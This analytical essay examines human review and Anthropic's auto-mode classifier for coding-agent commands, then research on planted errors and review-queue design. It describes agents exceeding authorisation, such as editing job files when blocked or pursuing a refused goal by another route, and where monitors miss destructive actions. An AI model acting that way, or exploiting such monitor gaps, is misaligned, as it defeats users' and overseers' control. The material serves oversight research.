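Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported that users approved 93% of prompts and attributed this to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention after too many prompts. As further evidence, the company's August 2026 post reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests.

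This contrast is weaker evidence than it looks, because plans and commands need changing at different rates. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of flawed items and wrongly rejects 2% of sound ones. If 1% of commands and 48% of plans are flawed, the reviewer will reject about 3% of commands and 39% of plans, even when paying equal attention to both.

Users are likely to object to plans more often than to commands. They may reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach, whereas by the time a command arrives, they may already have agreed to the plan it belongs to. Plans are also usually written in ordinary language, and rejecting one before work begins wastes little effort.

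The survey of 203 developers fits this explanation. When asked why they stepped in while an agent was working, 65% said it had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 54% said it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. Problems with direction are easier to notice in a plan than in one line of shell code. To compare how much attention reviewers give to plans and to commands, researchers need to plant flaws at the same rate in both.

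### The experiment with planted commands

Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study. It told them that the study would evaluate them, but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if the tester approved it. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the classifier that makes the decisions in auto mode.

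| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and the classifier caught 89.0%. If either could stop a command, together they would have blocked 943 (89.6%), only 0.6 percentage points more than the classifier alone.

The testers were a poor backup partly because they tended to miss the same commands as the classifier. If their misses had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that it allowed, but they caught only six. The commands that the classifier missed were probably harder for everyone to recognise.

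The testers also did worse as sessions went on, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level. The English mammogram readers' detection, by contrast, stayed fairly stable over long sessions. Fatigue is a plausible cause of the testers' decline, but people who approve without reading also get through more prompts in the same time, so the late group may contain more of them unless the vendor randomized the planted command's position before each session.

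### How far the result applies

Chance can't explain the low catch rate, since the 95% confidence interval runs only from about 12% to 16%. A bigger concern is that the testers worked in a test environment and not on their own projects. Some may have noticed that a command would delete everything and approved it because they had nothing to lose. People who could lose their own work might read more carefully.

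Planting only one command per person kept the testers from learning to expect traps, but it also means we can't tell whether about one tester in seven checks every command or every tester checks about one command in seven. An organisation could solve the problem by choosing different reviewers in the first case, but not in the second.

The post also gives no false-alarm rate for the testers, so we can't calculate their d′. If they refused 3% of the safe commands, which is the share of all prompts that Claude Code users refuse, d′ would be about 0.8. It would be about 1.5 if they refused 0.5%, and zero if they refused 13.6%. The testers may have been unable to recognise danger, or they may have had doubts and approved anyway.

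Anthropic published the experiment to support making auto mode the default in its own product. It says business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes), so it has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions. The classifier judges text, so it may catch "clearly dangerous" commands more easily than commands whose danger lies in another file. Still, these problems would have to be very large to close the gap. Even if people caught three times as many dangerous commands when working on their own projects, they would catch only 41%.

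People have caught far more in a different setting. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant for a day. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. The 34 people who decided on every action blocked 60% of the actions that went beyond the task and allowed 94% of those it required, which gives a d′ of about 1.8.

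These participants had no coding to do and saw only 18 prompts, more than a third of which involved an unrequested action. Each prompt also described the action in plain language, including any recipient or price. The comparison suggests that the 13.6% figure resulted from the conditions as well as the people. But an agent that runs hundreds of mostly harmless commands creates conditions much closer to those in Anthropic's experiment.

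### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also used a model to grade the harm in real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026. It included only sessions that its safety system had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

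These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, and the safety system flags 24 seriously harmful ones in each. If it flags 380 manual sessions and 1,000 auto-mode sessions in total, the rates will be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the modes are equally harmful. Anthropic's post doesn't give the share of sessions flagged in each mode.

Users also chose their mode, because auto mode was not yet the default. They may have kept manual approval for work on live systems, where mistakes do more damage. Manual sessions can also include commands that an allow-rule let through, so harm in those sessions doesn't always come from careless approval. The comparison is consistent with auto mode preventing harm, but it can't show how much harm it prevents.

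### How the automated check decides

According to Anthropic, auto mode always lets the agent read and search files without approval, and lets it edit files inside the project without a check because users can review those edits later. Most other actions, including shell commands, go to the classifier. Its first stage decides quickly and tends towards blocking. If that stage flags an action, a second stage reasons about it more carefully. Auto mode also disables allow-rules broad enough to let any code run.

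The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or descriptions. Anthropic removes these so that they can't bias the classifier toward approval. A human reviewer does see the agent's description, such as "Run the test suite", directly above the command.

In Anthropic's early tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by the company's employees. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone too far. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" has not clearly agreed to overwriting the project's shared history.

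*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this weakness with 128 deliberately ambiguous requests. One asked Claude to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system where similar jobs belonged to other tickets. Across all the requests, Claude attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them went beyond what the user had authorised. Auto mode allowed 115 of those 142, or 81%.

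Part of the problem was that 93 of the 253 actions were file edits, which the classifier never checked. When the agent couldn't find the command for cancelling a job, for instance, it could edit the file that listed the jobs. But the classifier also did badly on the 160 actions it did check. It blocked 27 of 91 unauthorised actions (30%) and 22 of 69 authorised ones (32%), which gives a d′ of roughly zero.

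The results behind that total varied widely between tasks. In the job-cancelling tasks, auto mode blocked 15 of 32 unauthorised actions and only 6 of 57 authorised ones. Ji and colleagues note that their figures aren't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they built the test around unclear boundaries. They also tested the version available in April 2026, and Anthropic has since given the classifier more context. The result still shows that a classifier can do well on typical actions and fail where the user's wishes are unclear.

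Auto mode is also weak against harm hidden in another file. Wu, Chen and colleagues ran it with other companies' models as both the agent and the classifier, so they tested its design more than the product. Of 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command ran a destructive tool, 62.7% ended in harm with auto mode, compared with 71.6% in a separate set-up with the same agent and no approval step.

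The researchers then replaced the classifier with a system that runs each command in an isolated copy of the project and shows another model what changed. Harm fell to 6.9%, and the new system wrongly blocked 2% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless. A list of actual changes might help human reviewers too, but these tests used only models as approvers.

Anthropic has also commissioned outside tests. The AI safety company Apollo Research shared a set of successful attacks, and Anthropic says that later improvements to the classifier reduced its miss rate on Apollo's attacks from 12% to 7%. In another evaluation, none of 720 attempts to hijack Claude through hidden instructions succeeded in auto mode. This result shows little about the classifier, because the success rate was only 0.09% when Anthropic's latest models ran with no approval step. The programmer Simon Willison (2026)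 wrote on his blog that he would like more independent confirmation of the hijacking result.

### Which prompts to replace

The case for replacing most prompts rests on how long careful human review takes. Suppose an agent runs 10,000 commands, of which 10 are dangerous. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the median review time for the simplest prompt was 16 seconds. At that rate, reviewing every command would take about 45 hours. Reviewers who catch 13.6% of dangerous commands would stop one or two. A classifier that catches 83 to 89% would stop eight or nine. It would also wrongly block about 40 safe commands, and the agent would usually have to try again each time.

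The comparison is simpler for people who already skip the prompts, because even a classifier that misses a lot would give them more protection than they have now.

The case against relying on the classifier is strongest when reviewers are careful and requests are unclear. The classifier has to infer which job a user meant to cancel, which the user already knows. In its earlier post, Anthropic said that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action. The classifier caught only 30% of the ambiguous actions that reached it, while Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, doing a different task, caught 45% with the least informative prompt. These figures can't show who would do better on the same commands, but they make it unsafe to assume that the classifier always would. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

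Letting users write their own rules in advance worked badly in Yan's experiment. One group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four types of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to prompts. They then blocked only 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% in the group that decided on every action. When an unrequested action went ahead, it was nearly always because someone had approved it at the prompt. Setting the rules may have made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk, though the experiment didn't test this.

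Refusing a command may not stop an agent from pursuing the goal behind it. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and carried on another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the limits they had tried to set. A prompt could offer separate options for refusing the command and refusing the goal, so that reviewers can indicate whether the agent should try another approach.

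Alternatively, an automated check can approve routine actions and send the doubtful ones to a person. In Yan's third group, the model approved eight of the 18 actions and sent the other ten to the user, including all seven unrequested ones. Users still approved the unrequested actions 46% of the time, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed everything. Some may have wanted the extra help, since most people in every group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. But if an action must never happen, a rule that blocks it is safer than a prompt.

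## Second reviewers and planted errors

A second check is useful only if it catches flaws the first one misses. The testers in Anthropic's experiment would have added almost nothing to the classifier's catch rate, because they approved nearly all the dangerous commands it let through. Two human reviewers can likewise miss the same flaws.

Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of flaws, and the software holds back any item that either of them flags. If their misses are unrelated, 4% of flaws will get past both (0.2 × 0.2). If they always miss the same flaws, 20% will get past both, and the second reviewer catches nothing new. In the queue of 1,000 items with 20 flaws, about one flaw would go undetected in the first case and four in the second.

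Research on rare targets does not clearly show how much a second person helps. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which a second searcher reduced the low-prevalence effect and another, by Wolfe and colleagues, in which a second searcher did not. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* appears to cite the same work by Wolfe and colleagues as evidence that a second searcher did reduce the effect. Both descriptions could be accurate, because two people can miss fewer targets than one person and still miss rare targets more often than common ones.

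### Random and repeatable misses

In *Errors in visual search*, Li, Hulleman and Wolfe (2024) devised a test for whether people miss targets at random or keep missing the same ones. Participants searched displays of 18 or 36 letters for a T among Ls. Each display appeared twice during the session, mixed in with the others. P1 is the share of Ts that a person missed the first time, P2 the share missed the second time, and P12 the share missed both times.

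If misses are random, missing a T once doesn't change the chance of missing it again, so P12 = P1 × P2. If misses are completely repeatable, P12 equals the smaller of P1 and P2. Someone who misses 10% of the Ts each time would miss 1% of them twice in the first case and 10% in the second. When P12 falls in between, Li and colleagues estimate the share of targets that the person can't find at all, here called u:

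u = (P12 − P1 × P2) / (1 − P1 − P2 + P12)

With white letters on a plain grey background, u was not significantly different from zero, so people missed Ts almost entirely at random. In two more experiments, the letters varied in brightness and the background had a patchy texture, roughly like a mammogram's. People then missed some Ts at random and others repeatedly, and more of the repeatable misses involved faint letters.

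Li and colleagues also tried guiding people's attention when a display appeared for the second time. Neither a dot that jumped around the screen nor a frame that spiralled outwards made a difference. Drawing a box around every letter reduced misses, mainly the repeatable ones, but people took longer. Review software could similarly outline every figure in a report without judging which ones are wrong.

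The same person saw each display twice, so these experiments can't show how often two people miss the same target. To find out, an organisation can give two reviewers the same flawed items without letting either see the other's answers. Suppose there are 100 flaws, each reviewer misses 20, and they miss 12 in common. If their misses were unrelated, they would both miss only about four. The formula gives u = 0.08/0.72, which suggests that about 11 of the 100 flaws would get past any number of reviewers like these.

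That estimate is rough, because few flaws are impossible to find. Suppose instead that half the flaws are easy and half are hard, and that each reviewer misses 5% of the easy ones and 35% of the hard ones. Each still misses 20% overall, but both miss about 6%, even though neither influences the other and every flaw can be found. The test therefore measures how much a second reviewer adds, but not why the two reviewers miss the same flaws. It also needs many flaws, because with only 20, one or two shared misses could easily be due to chance.

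### Why reviewers miss the same flaws

Reviewers tend to miss the same flaws in difficult items under any working conditions, but showing them the same machine suggestion can increase the overlap. Suppose two reviewers and a machine each miss 20% of flaws when working independently. Each reviewer then copies the machine's answer half the time and otherwise judges alone. A reviewer's miss rate falls to 10% on flaws the machine flags and rises to 60% on flaws it passes. Each reviewer still misses 20% overall, so their individual scores don't change, but the share of flaws that both reviewers miss rises from 4% to 8%.

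Letting the second reviewer see the first decision can do more harm. If the second reviewer accepts half of the first reviewer's approvals without checking the output, 12% of the flaws get past both of them.

A shared quota can lead both reviewers to skip the same step, such as opening the source document. They can also tire at the same point in a batch, which is why the English mammography trial had the two experts read some batches in opposite orders. These conditions can raise agreement between reviewers, so a manager who tracks agreement could mistake the problem for an improvement.

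### Settling disagreements

When two reviewers disagree, someone has to decide what happens to the item. The table compares the options for reviewers who, like reviewer A in the earlier examples, each catch 80% of flaws and wrongly flag 10% of sound items. It assumes their errors are unrelated.

| Rule | Flaws caught (of 20) | False alarms (of 980) | Work for 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 16.0 | 98 | 1,000 reviews |
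| Flag if either reviewer flags | 19.2 | 186 | 2,000 reviews |
| Flag only if both flag | 12.8 | 10 | 2,000 reviews |
| Majority of three | 17.9 | 27 | 3,000 reviews |
| Third reviewer settles disagreements | 17.9 | 27 | 2,183 reviews |
| Discussion, right answer wins 90% of the time | 18.6 | 27 | 2,000 reviews, 183 discussions |
| Discussion, right answer wins half the time | 16.0 | 98 | 2,000 reviews, 183 discussions |
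| Expert decides whenever either flags | 18.2 | 9 | 2,205 reviews |

Flagging every item that either reviewer marks catches the most flaws but nearly doubles the false alarms. That is reasonable if a false alarm wastes a few seconds, but not if it means withdrawing a correct diagnosis. Requiring both reviewers to mark an item catches fewer flaws than one reviewer working alone.

Taking the majority of three reviews gives the same results as calling in a third reviewer only when the first two disagree, because a third vote can't change the outcome when the first two agree. The second method saves more than 800 reviews.

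Whether discussion helps depends on why reviewers change their minds. If one reviewer can point to the line that proves the error, the pair will usually settle on the right answer. But if the more senior or confident reviewer prevails regardless of the evidence, and is no more accurate than the other, the pair does no better than a single reviewer and takes more than twice the reviewer time.

The last row assumes an expert who is right 95% of the time. The expert removes most of the false alarms but also dismisses about one real flaw, so an expert who is hurried or inclined to trust the machine could cancel the benefit of the second reviewer.

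None of the two-reviewer rules can catch a flaw that both reviewers approved. If shared conditions raise their joint misses from 4% to 12%, the either-flags rule catches 17.6 flaws instead of 19.2, and the third reviewer or expert never sees the ones both missed. Sending that person a random sample of jointly approved items would at least reveal the problem. False alarms can also coincide because some sound items look wrong to everyone, so the either-flags rule may raise fewer false alarms than the table suggests.

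### Combining very fast answers

Combining several people's answers can also make up for errors caused by speed. In *Embracing Error to Enable Rapid Crowdsourcing*, Krishna, Hata and colleagues (2016) deliberately showed workers images too fast for them to label every one correctly. Each image stayed on screen for a tenth of a second, and workers pressed the space bar whenever they saw the target, such as a dog. The instructions told them that they would miss some.

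By the time a worker pressed the key, several more images had passed. In a calibration test with 1,000 workers, the delay averaged 378 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 92. The researchers therefore treated each key press as evidence about the images shown around 400 milliseconds earlier and spread the probability over them in a bell curve. One worker's key presses left several candidates for each dog, but every worker saw the images in a different random order, so the dog had different neighbours each time. By combining the probabilities from five workers, the researchers could tell the real dogs from the other candidates.

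They compared this with three workers who labelled the same items at their own pace. Precision in the table is the share of selected items that were correct, and the catch rate is the share of correct items that the workers found.

| Task | Seconds per worker, own pace / fast | Precision, own pace / fast | Catch rate, own pace / fast | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find images of a given kind | 1.70 / 0.10 | 97% / 97% | 96% / 81% | 10.2 times |
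| Find positive tweets | 4.25 / 0.25 | 93% / 94% | 97% / 84% | 10.2 times |
| Find synonyms | 6.23 / 0.60 | 89% / 88% | 94% / 86% | 6.2 times |
| Find articles on a topic | 14.33 / 2.00 | 96% / 95% | 94% / 81% | 10.8 times |

The speedup compares people's total time. For images, three people taking 1.7 seconds each spend 5.1 seconds in total, while five people taking 0.1 seconds each spend half a second. Speedups on individual tasks ranged from 6.2 times to 11.4 times, with the highest for finding images of people eating breakfast.

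This method suits someone collecting examples for a dataset who can replace the missed ones from a large supply. It is less suitable for catching flaws, because the share of images missed rose from 4% to 19%. Combining ten workers on one kind of image brought the catch rate back to 96% and still gave a speedup of 5.1 times. But more workers can't help much with items that everyone overlooks, and 72% of the missed images were unusual examples of their kind. A reviewer looking for an AI's strangest mistakes would probably have the same trouble.

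The method also worked badly when people had to notice that something was absent. When workers had to react to images without a dog, they caught only 31% of them at a tenth of a second per image. Reaching 90% took half a second per image, which reduced the speedup to about twofold.

The experiment with articles doesn't show that the method works for reading. The articles averaged 105 words and stayed on screen for two seconds, about a tenth of the time most adults would need to read them. Workers could presumably recognise a topic such as housing from a few words, but they couldn't check a calculation that way or notice that one sentence contradicted another. Krishna and colleagues did not test such tasks, but a reviewer who has to read and compare passages would probably need so much more time that little of the speedup would remain. The delay before each key press would also vary more,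 making it harder to match a response to an item.

### Planting errors in the queue

Krishna and colleagues put a few images with known answers into each stream, partly to reject workers who reacted to none of them. Planted errors in a review queue can measure the catch rate in the same way.

Airports have long used a version of planted errors called threat image projection (TIP). The X-ray system adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag, then tells the screener whether they found it. Many countries require TIP, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022).

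The organisation first has to choose which errors to plant, ideally from real mistakes it has already found in the model's output. The planted errors should include every important kind of flaw, because catch rates can vary widely between kinds. Workers in the emissions experiment caught far more altered digits than breaches of the rules on what to count, so an organisation that planted only altered digits would overestimate how well its reviewers catch errors.

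The planted items then have to look like ordinary ones. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 TIP images from their own airport. After adjusting for their sampling method, they found that 34% of the images looked unrealistic. Some threats seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe, or lay at an odd angle. Other images showed an implausible scenario, such as a gun on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it. These problems affected 65% of images with the threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with the threat in a bag.

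Screeners who recognise such signs can score well without being good at finding weapons. The average catch rate at that airport was 88%, but the rate for real threats could be lower. In a text queue, a different date format or writing style could reveal that an error was planted. The software also has to intercept any planted item the reviewer approves, so that it never reaches a customer or runs on a computer.

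The right share of planted errors depends on how quickly the organisation needs a result. A moderator who handles 1,500 items a day would see 60 planted errors in four days if they made up 1% of the queue. A radiologist who takes 20 minutes per scan would need 20 hours to read 60 planted cases. Planting errors might also make reviewers more alert, because flaws become more common. Adding 20 flawed items to a queue of 1,000 that already has 20 raises the share of flawed items from 2% to nearly 4%. If reviewers do become more alert, the catch rate will fall again when the planting stops.

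A reviewer's score is the share of planted errors they flag, preferably calculated separately for each kind of error. The score doesn't measure false alarms, so someone also has to recheck a sample of the ordinary items that reviewers flagged.

### How many planted errors are enough

A reviewer who catches all of 60 planted errors could still miss about one flaw in twenty. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of missing none of n planted errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 60, this chance falls to 5% when p is 4.9%, so 4.9% is the upper 95% bound on the miss rate. The bound is roughly 3/n, which gives 5% here.

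If the reviewer catches 80 of 100 planted errors, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/100), or four percentage points. The 95% margin is about twice that, so the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 72% to 88%.

| Planted errors | Highest likely miss rate if the reviewer misses none | Margin around a catch rate of 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | ±18 points |
| 60 | 4.9% | ±10 points |
| 100 | 3.0% | ±8 points |
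| 400 | 0.7% | ±4 points |

Comparing reviewers takes even more data. If one reviewer catches 80 of 100 planted errors and another catches 70, the difference is 10 points with a margin of error of about 12, so they may be equally good.

Small samples are a problem for organisations that set a regular target. According to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US Congress's audit office, airport screeners get remedial training if they score below a target on TIP images in any month. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) keeps the target secret. If it were 80%, a screener with a true catch rate of 85% who saw 20 planted threats a month would miss the target by chance about one month in six, and would have almost a 90% chance of missing it at least once in a year.

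Pooling results from many people gives a much more precise figure for the whole operation and can show which kinds of threat they miss. TSA had trouble doing this because airports reported incomplete TIP results, partly due to incompatible software and a lack of automatic uploading, according to FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report*. GAO (2016) recommended that TSA collect complete results and analyse them nationally, and TSA agreed.

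### How planted errors change what people catch

Planted errors can also improve detection. Becker and colleagues tested this in four experiments with students searching for letters. In the first, 102 people searched 250 ordinary displays, 10% of which had a target, both with and without extra displays that gave feedback. For about half the participants, the extra displays were 50 "probes" scattered among the ordinary ones. Every probe contained a target, and after the person answered, a red circle showed where it was.

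People found more of the targets in the ordinary displays when the session included probes, and false alarms stayed rare. The other participants saw their 50 extra displays in one block mid-session, half with a target, and improved about as much. Scattering the probes would disrupt work less and also measure performance over time.

The benefit depended on what the probes contained. In the second experiment, people looked for either a T or an O. When every probe contained a T, for example, people got better at finding Ts but no better at finding Os. A third experiment, with eye-tracking, helps explain this. The overall catch rate rose from 68.0% to 75.6% with probes. People looked first at letters that resembled the target they had seen most often in the probes, but they did not look at more letters before deciding that a target was absent.

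A reviewer who often sees planted arithmetic errors may likewise get better at spotting arithmetic errors but not invented quotations, so the planted errors should change as the model's real mistakes change. The laboratory experiments also used far more probes than most review queues could include. In the first experiment, scattered probes raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%, so planted errors in 1% of items might have a much smaller effect.

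The fourth experiment tested whether the feedback was necessary. Probes helped people find more of both probe targets when they got feedback, but only the more common one when they didn't. The group with feedback also had a higher overall catch rate, 75.1% compared with 68.0%. But those averages include a block without probes, in which neither group got feedback, and the gain from adding probes didn't differ reliably between the groups. Feedback on a missed probe probably helps, since it makes sure the person sees the target, but the evidence is weak.

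Evidence that planted threats improve detection at airports is also limited. Becker and colleagues describe research that found higher detection rates at airports that had adopted threat image projection (TIP) than at those that had not, but the airports may have differed in other ways. US data on TIP performance are secret, so outsiders cannot easily check the effect.

Unlike feedback on planted errors, feedback on every item mostly confirms that nothing was there when targets are rare, so people may learn to expect nothing. This may be why Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in threshold with feedback on every item, by nearly one standard deviation. Summaries after a block of displays had no reliable effect, but all six estimates came from one publication.

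The content of feedback also matters. In *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, 60 people without medical training looked for cancers in 500 mammograms, 4% of which contained one. After each block, one group read that most people missed 20% of cancers but that they were missing about 40%, whatever their real score. This group then missed fewer cancers and raised more false alarms than people without feedback. Their ability to tell cancers from normal mammograms (d′) did not change, so they had only become more willing to report a cancer. False praise had no detectable effect.

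People in another experiment received false feedback that they were doing badly on both misses and false alarms. They raised more false alarms than the group without feedback and did not miss significantly fewer cancers. Honest feedback may work differently, but a dashboard that shows only missed errors could push reviewers towards flagging too much. False scores would also become useless once reviewers found out about them.

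The same paper tested two honest ways to motivate people. Signing a pledge to search carefully reduced misses in a letter search but not in mammograms. Reading about the medical importance of the task reduced missed cancers, with no detectable rise in false alarms. Each group had only 20 people, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

People who know they are being watched may miss slightly fewer targets. In *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search*, students who knew that somebody would analyse a recording of them missed 30.7% of the rarest targets, compared with 33.4% when no camera was present. The miss rate stayed high, so telling reviewers that the queue contains planted errors without planting any is unlikely to be enough.

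### Cheaper signs of rubber-stamping

Planted errors take work to prepare, so managers often look for signs of careless review in data the software already collects, such as very short review times. A reviewer who approves a 300-word answer in two seconds can't have read it. Other short times are harder to interpret, because skilled people work quickly and some flaws are obvious at a glance. The workers who found dogs needed only a tenth of a second per image. Long times aren't good evidence of care either, because a reviewer can leave an item open while doing something else. In the emissions experiment, average time did not differ between right and wrong answers.

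Long runs of approvals are normal when flaws are rare. In a queue of 1,000 items with 20 flaws in random places, even a perfect reviewer is almost certain to approve at least 100 in a row. A rule to investigate anyone who does this would apply to nearly everybody. It would also give careless reviewers a reason to reject an item now and then.

A low rate of disagreement with the model has the same weakness, and requiring a minimum rate wouldn't help, because reviewers could meet it by flagging items at random. A sudden change may be more informative. If a reviewer's disagreement rate halves after a new quota while the model and the items stay the same, the quota is a likely cause, though the reviewer could also have stopped raising false alarms.

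Asking reviewers how hard they tried can be misleading too. In the false-feedback experiment with mammograms, people told they were doing badly missed fewer cancers than those who were praised, but they rated their own effort lowest, at 3.8 out of 5 compared with 4.5 for the praised group.

If few reviewers are careless, even a fairly good warning sign will mostly flag careful ones. Suppose 10 of 100 reviewers approve outputs without checking them, and the sign appears in 9 of those 10 and in 18 of the other 90. Two thirds of the 27 flagged reviewers are doing their job properly. A manager could test all 27 with more planted errors before drawing conclusions about any of them.

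## Planning a review queue for AI outputs

A manager can plant errors in the queue, measure what share of them reviewers catch at a slow pace and at a fast one, and use the two rates to work out how best to divide the available review time.

### Reviewing everything or only part of the queue

Suppose an organisation produces 10,000 AI outputs a day, 1% of them flawed, and has 40 hours of reviewer time to check them. If reviewers check every output, they have 14.4 seconds for each. If they catch 40% of flaws at that pace (an invented rate), they find 40 of the 100 flawed outputs.

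Alternatively, an automated filter could score every output for signs of a flaw and send reviewers the 2,000 most suspicious, which gives them 72 seconds for each. If those 2,000 include 90 of the flawed outputs and reviewers catch 75% of them, they find about 68. A random sample of 2,000 would allow the same time per output but include only about 20 flawed ones.

| Plan | Seconds per item | Flaws in the reviewed items | Catch rate | Flaws found (of 100) |
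|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 14.4 | 100 | 40% | 40 |
| Review what the filter passes on | 72 | 90 | 75% | 67.5 |
| Review a random fifth | 72 | 20 | 75% | 15 |

The share of all flaws that a filter passes on is its recall, r. If there are D flaws, reviewers find D × r × (slow catch rate) with the filter and D × (fast catch rate) without it. D cancels out, so filtering finds more flaws when:

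r × (slow catch rate) > fast catch rate

With these catch rates, the filter needs a recall above 0.40/0.75, or 53%, to find more flaws than a full review, so even a mediocre filter would help. If reviewers caught 70% of flaws in 14.4 seconds, the filter would need a recall above 93%, and the one in the example would make the review worse. A random fifth of the outputs has a recall of 20%. Reviewing it finds more flaws than a full review only if spending five times as long on each output makes reviewers more than five times as likely to catch a flaw.

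The condition counts all flaws as equally harmful, but a filter trained to spot abusive language might send every insult to reviewers and drop a wrong drug dose. If each of the 10 flaws the filter drops did nearly eight times as much harm as each of the others, reviewing everything would prevent as much harm as filtering, even though it catches far fewer flaws.

Filtering usually reduces false alarms because reviewers see fewer sound items. If they wrongly flag 5% of sound items at either pace, a full review produces 495 false alarms a day and the filtered queue about 96. At five minutes each, resolving them takes 41 hours for the full review and eight for the filtered queue. The sound items that a filter passes on probably look more suspicious than average, so reviewers may wrongly flag more than 5% of them. They would have to flag 26% to produce as many false alarms as the full review.

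Filtering also makes flaws more common among the items reviewers see. In the example, the base rate rises from 1% to 4.5%, so reviewers meet a flaw about once in 22 items instead of once in 100. Given the low-prevalence effect, this could raise the catch rate even without the extra time. A manager should therefore measure the slow catch rate on items the filter has sent to reviewers, at the base rate they will see.

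### Checking what the filter drops

If nobody reviews the 8,000 dropped items, the filter will appear to have perfect recall, because reviewers can find flaws only in the items it sends them. The classifier that checks coding agents' commands has the same weakness if people look only at what it blocks. To see what a filter misses, reviewers have to check a random sample of what it drops.

If reviewers check 100 dropped items a day at 72 seconds each, the checks take two hours and leave about 68 seconds for each of the other 2,000 items. Only one dropped item in 800 has a flaw, so over 20 working days the sample will contain two or three flaws, and reviewers will probably find two. Two finds give only a very rough measurement, because they are consistent with the filter dropping anywhere from about 1 to 39 flaws a day, or a recall of roughly 70% to 99%.

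The sample is more useful for detecting a drop in the filter's recall. If an update to the model or the filter cut recall to 50%, reviewers would find about nine flaws in the sample over the same period instead of two, so they would notice within weeks, though not within a day.

Content moderators face the same problem when they estimate how many posts on a platform break its rules. TSPA calls this figure a "premium metric" because it requires careful review of a random sample of all content, which has to be large when violations are rare. Platforms more often publish the number of posts they removed, which doesn't show how many they missed. Sampling more heavily from items just below the filter's cut-off can make the estimate more efficient, but some of the sample still has to come from the items the filter scores as safest, because its worst misses may be among them.

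Reviewers should not know which items come from the sample. If they reviewed it as a separate batch, where one item in 800 is flawed, they would soon expect to find nothing. If the software mixes the 100 sampled items with the other 2,000, the share of flawed items they see barely changes.

### When volume doubles and staff does not

Suppose the organisation now produces 20,000 outputs a day, with 200 flaws, and still has 40 reviewer-hours. The same filter sends reviewers 4,000 items containing 180 of the flaws. Reviewers can spend 36 seconds on each item, and at that pace they catch 60% of those flaws. The organisation could instead narrow the filter to the 2,000 most suspicious items, which contain 140 of the flaws. It could also keep the old pace and let items wait, or release only as many outputs as reviewers can handle.

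| Response | Seconds per item | Flaws caught that day | Flaws released that day | Other cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter reviews | 36 | 108 | 92 | – |
| Narrower filter | 72 | 105 | 95 | – |
| Backlog, with waiting items held back | 72 | 67.5 | 42.5 | 2,000 more items waiting each day |
| Slower release (10,000 outputs) | 72 | 67.5 | 32.5 | Half the outputs not released |

Shorter reviews and a narrower filter catch the most flaws, but they release nearly three times as many as before the volume doubled. Which works better depends on how quickly the catch rate falls as reviews get shorter and how well the filter ranks the items. A backlog protects users only if the organisation holds items back until they are reviewed. If the items are already public, like posts on a social network, the 90 flaws in the backlog do harm before anyone reviews them. After five days the backlog would hold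 10,000 items, or a full week's work. Slower release lets the fewest flaws through but halves the output.

A more accurate model may not solve the problem either. If the volume doubles and the share of flawed outputs halves, there are still 100 flaws a day. Reviewers who check everything would then have 7.2 seconds per item and see a flaw only once in 200 items, so they would probably miss more flaws.

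A manager with an output target has a reason to choose shorter reviews over a slower release. Backlogs appear on a dashboard and a slower release affects sales, but nobody sees the additional missed flaws unless someone measures them. The decision should therefore rest with someone who is accountable for the harm those flaws cause and has the authority to slow the release. It shouldn't fall to individual reviewers, who can deal with a growing queue only by working faster. The organisation can set a rule in advance, such as slowing the release whenever the review time per item falls below 60 seconds.

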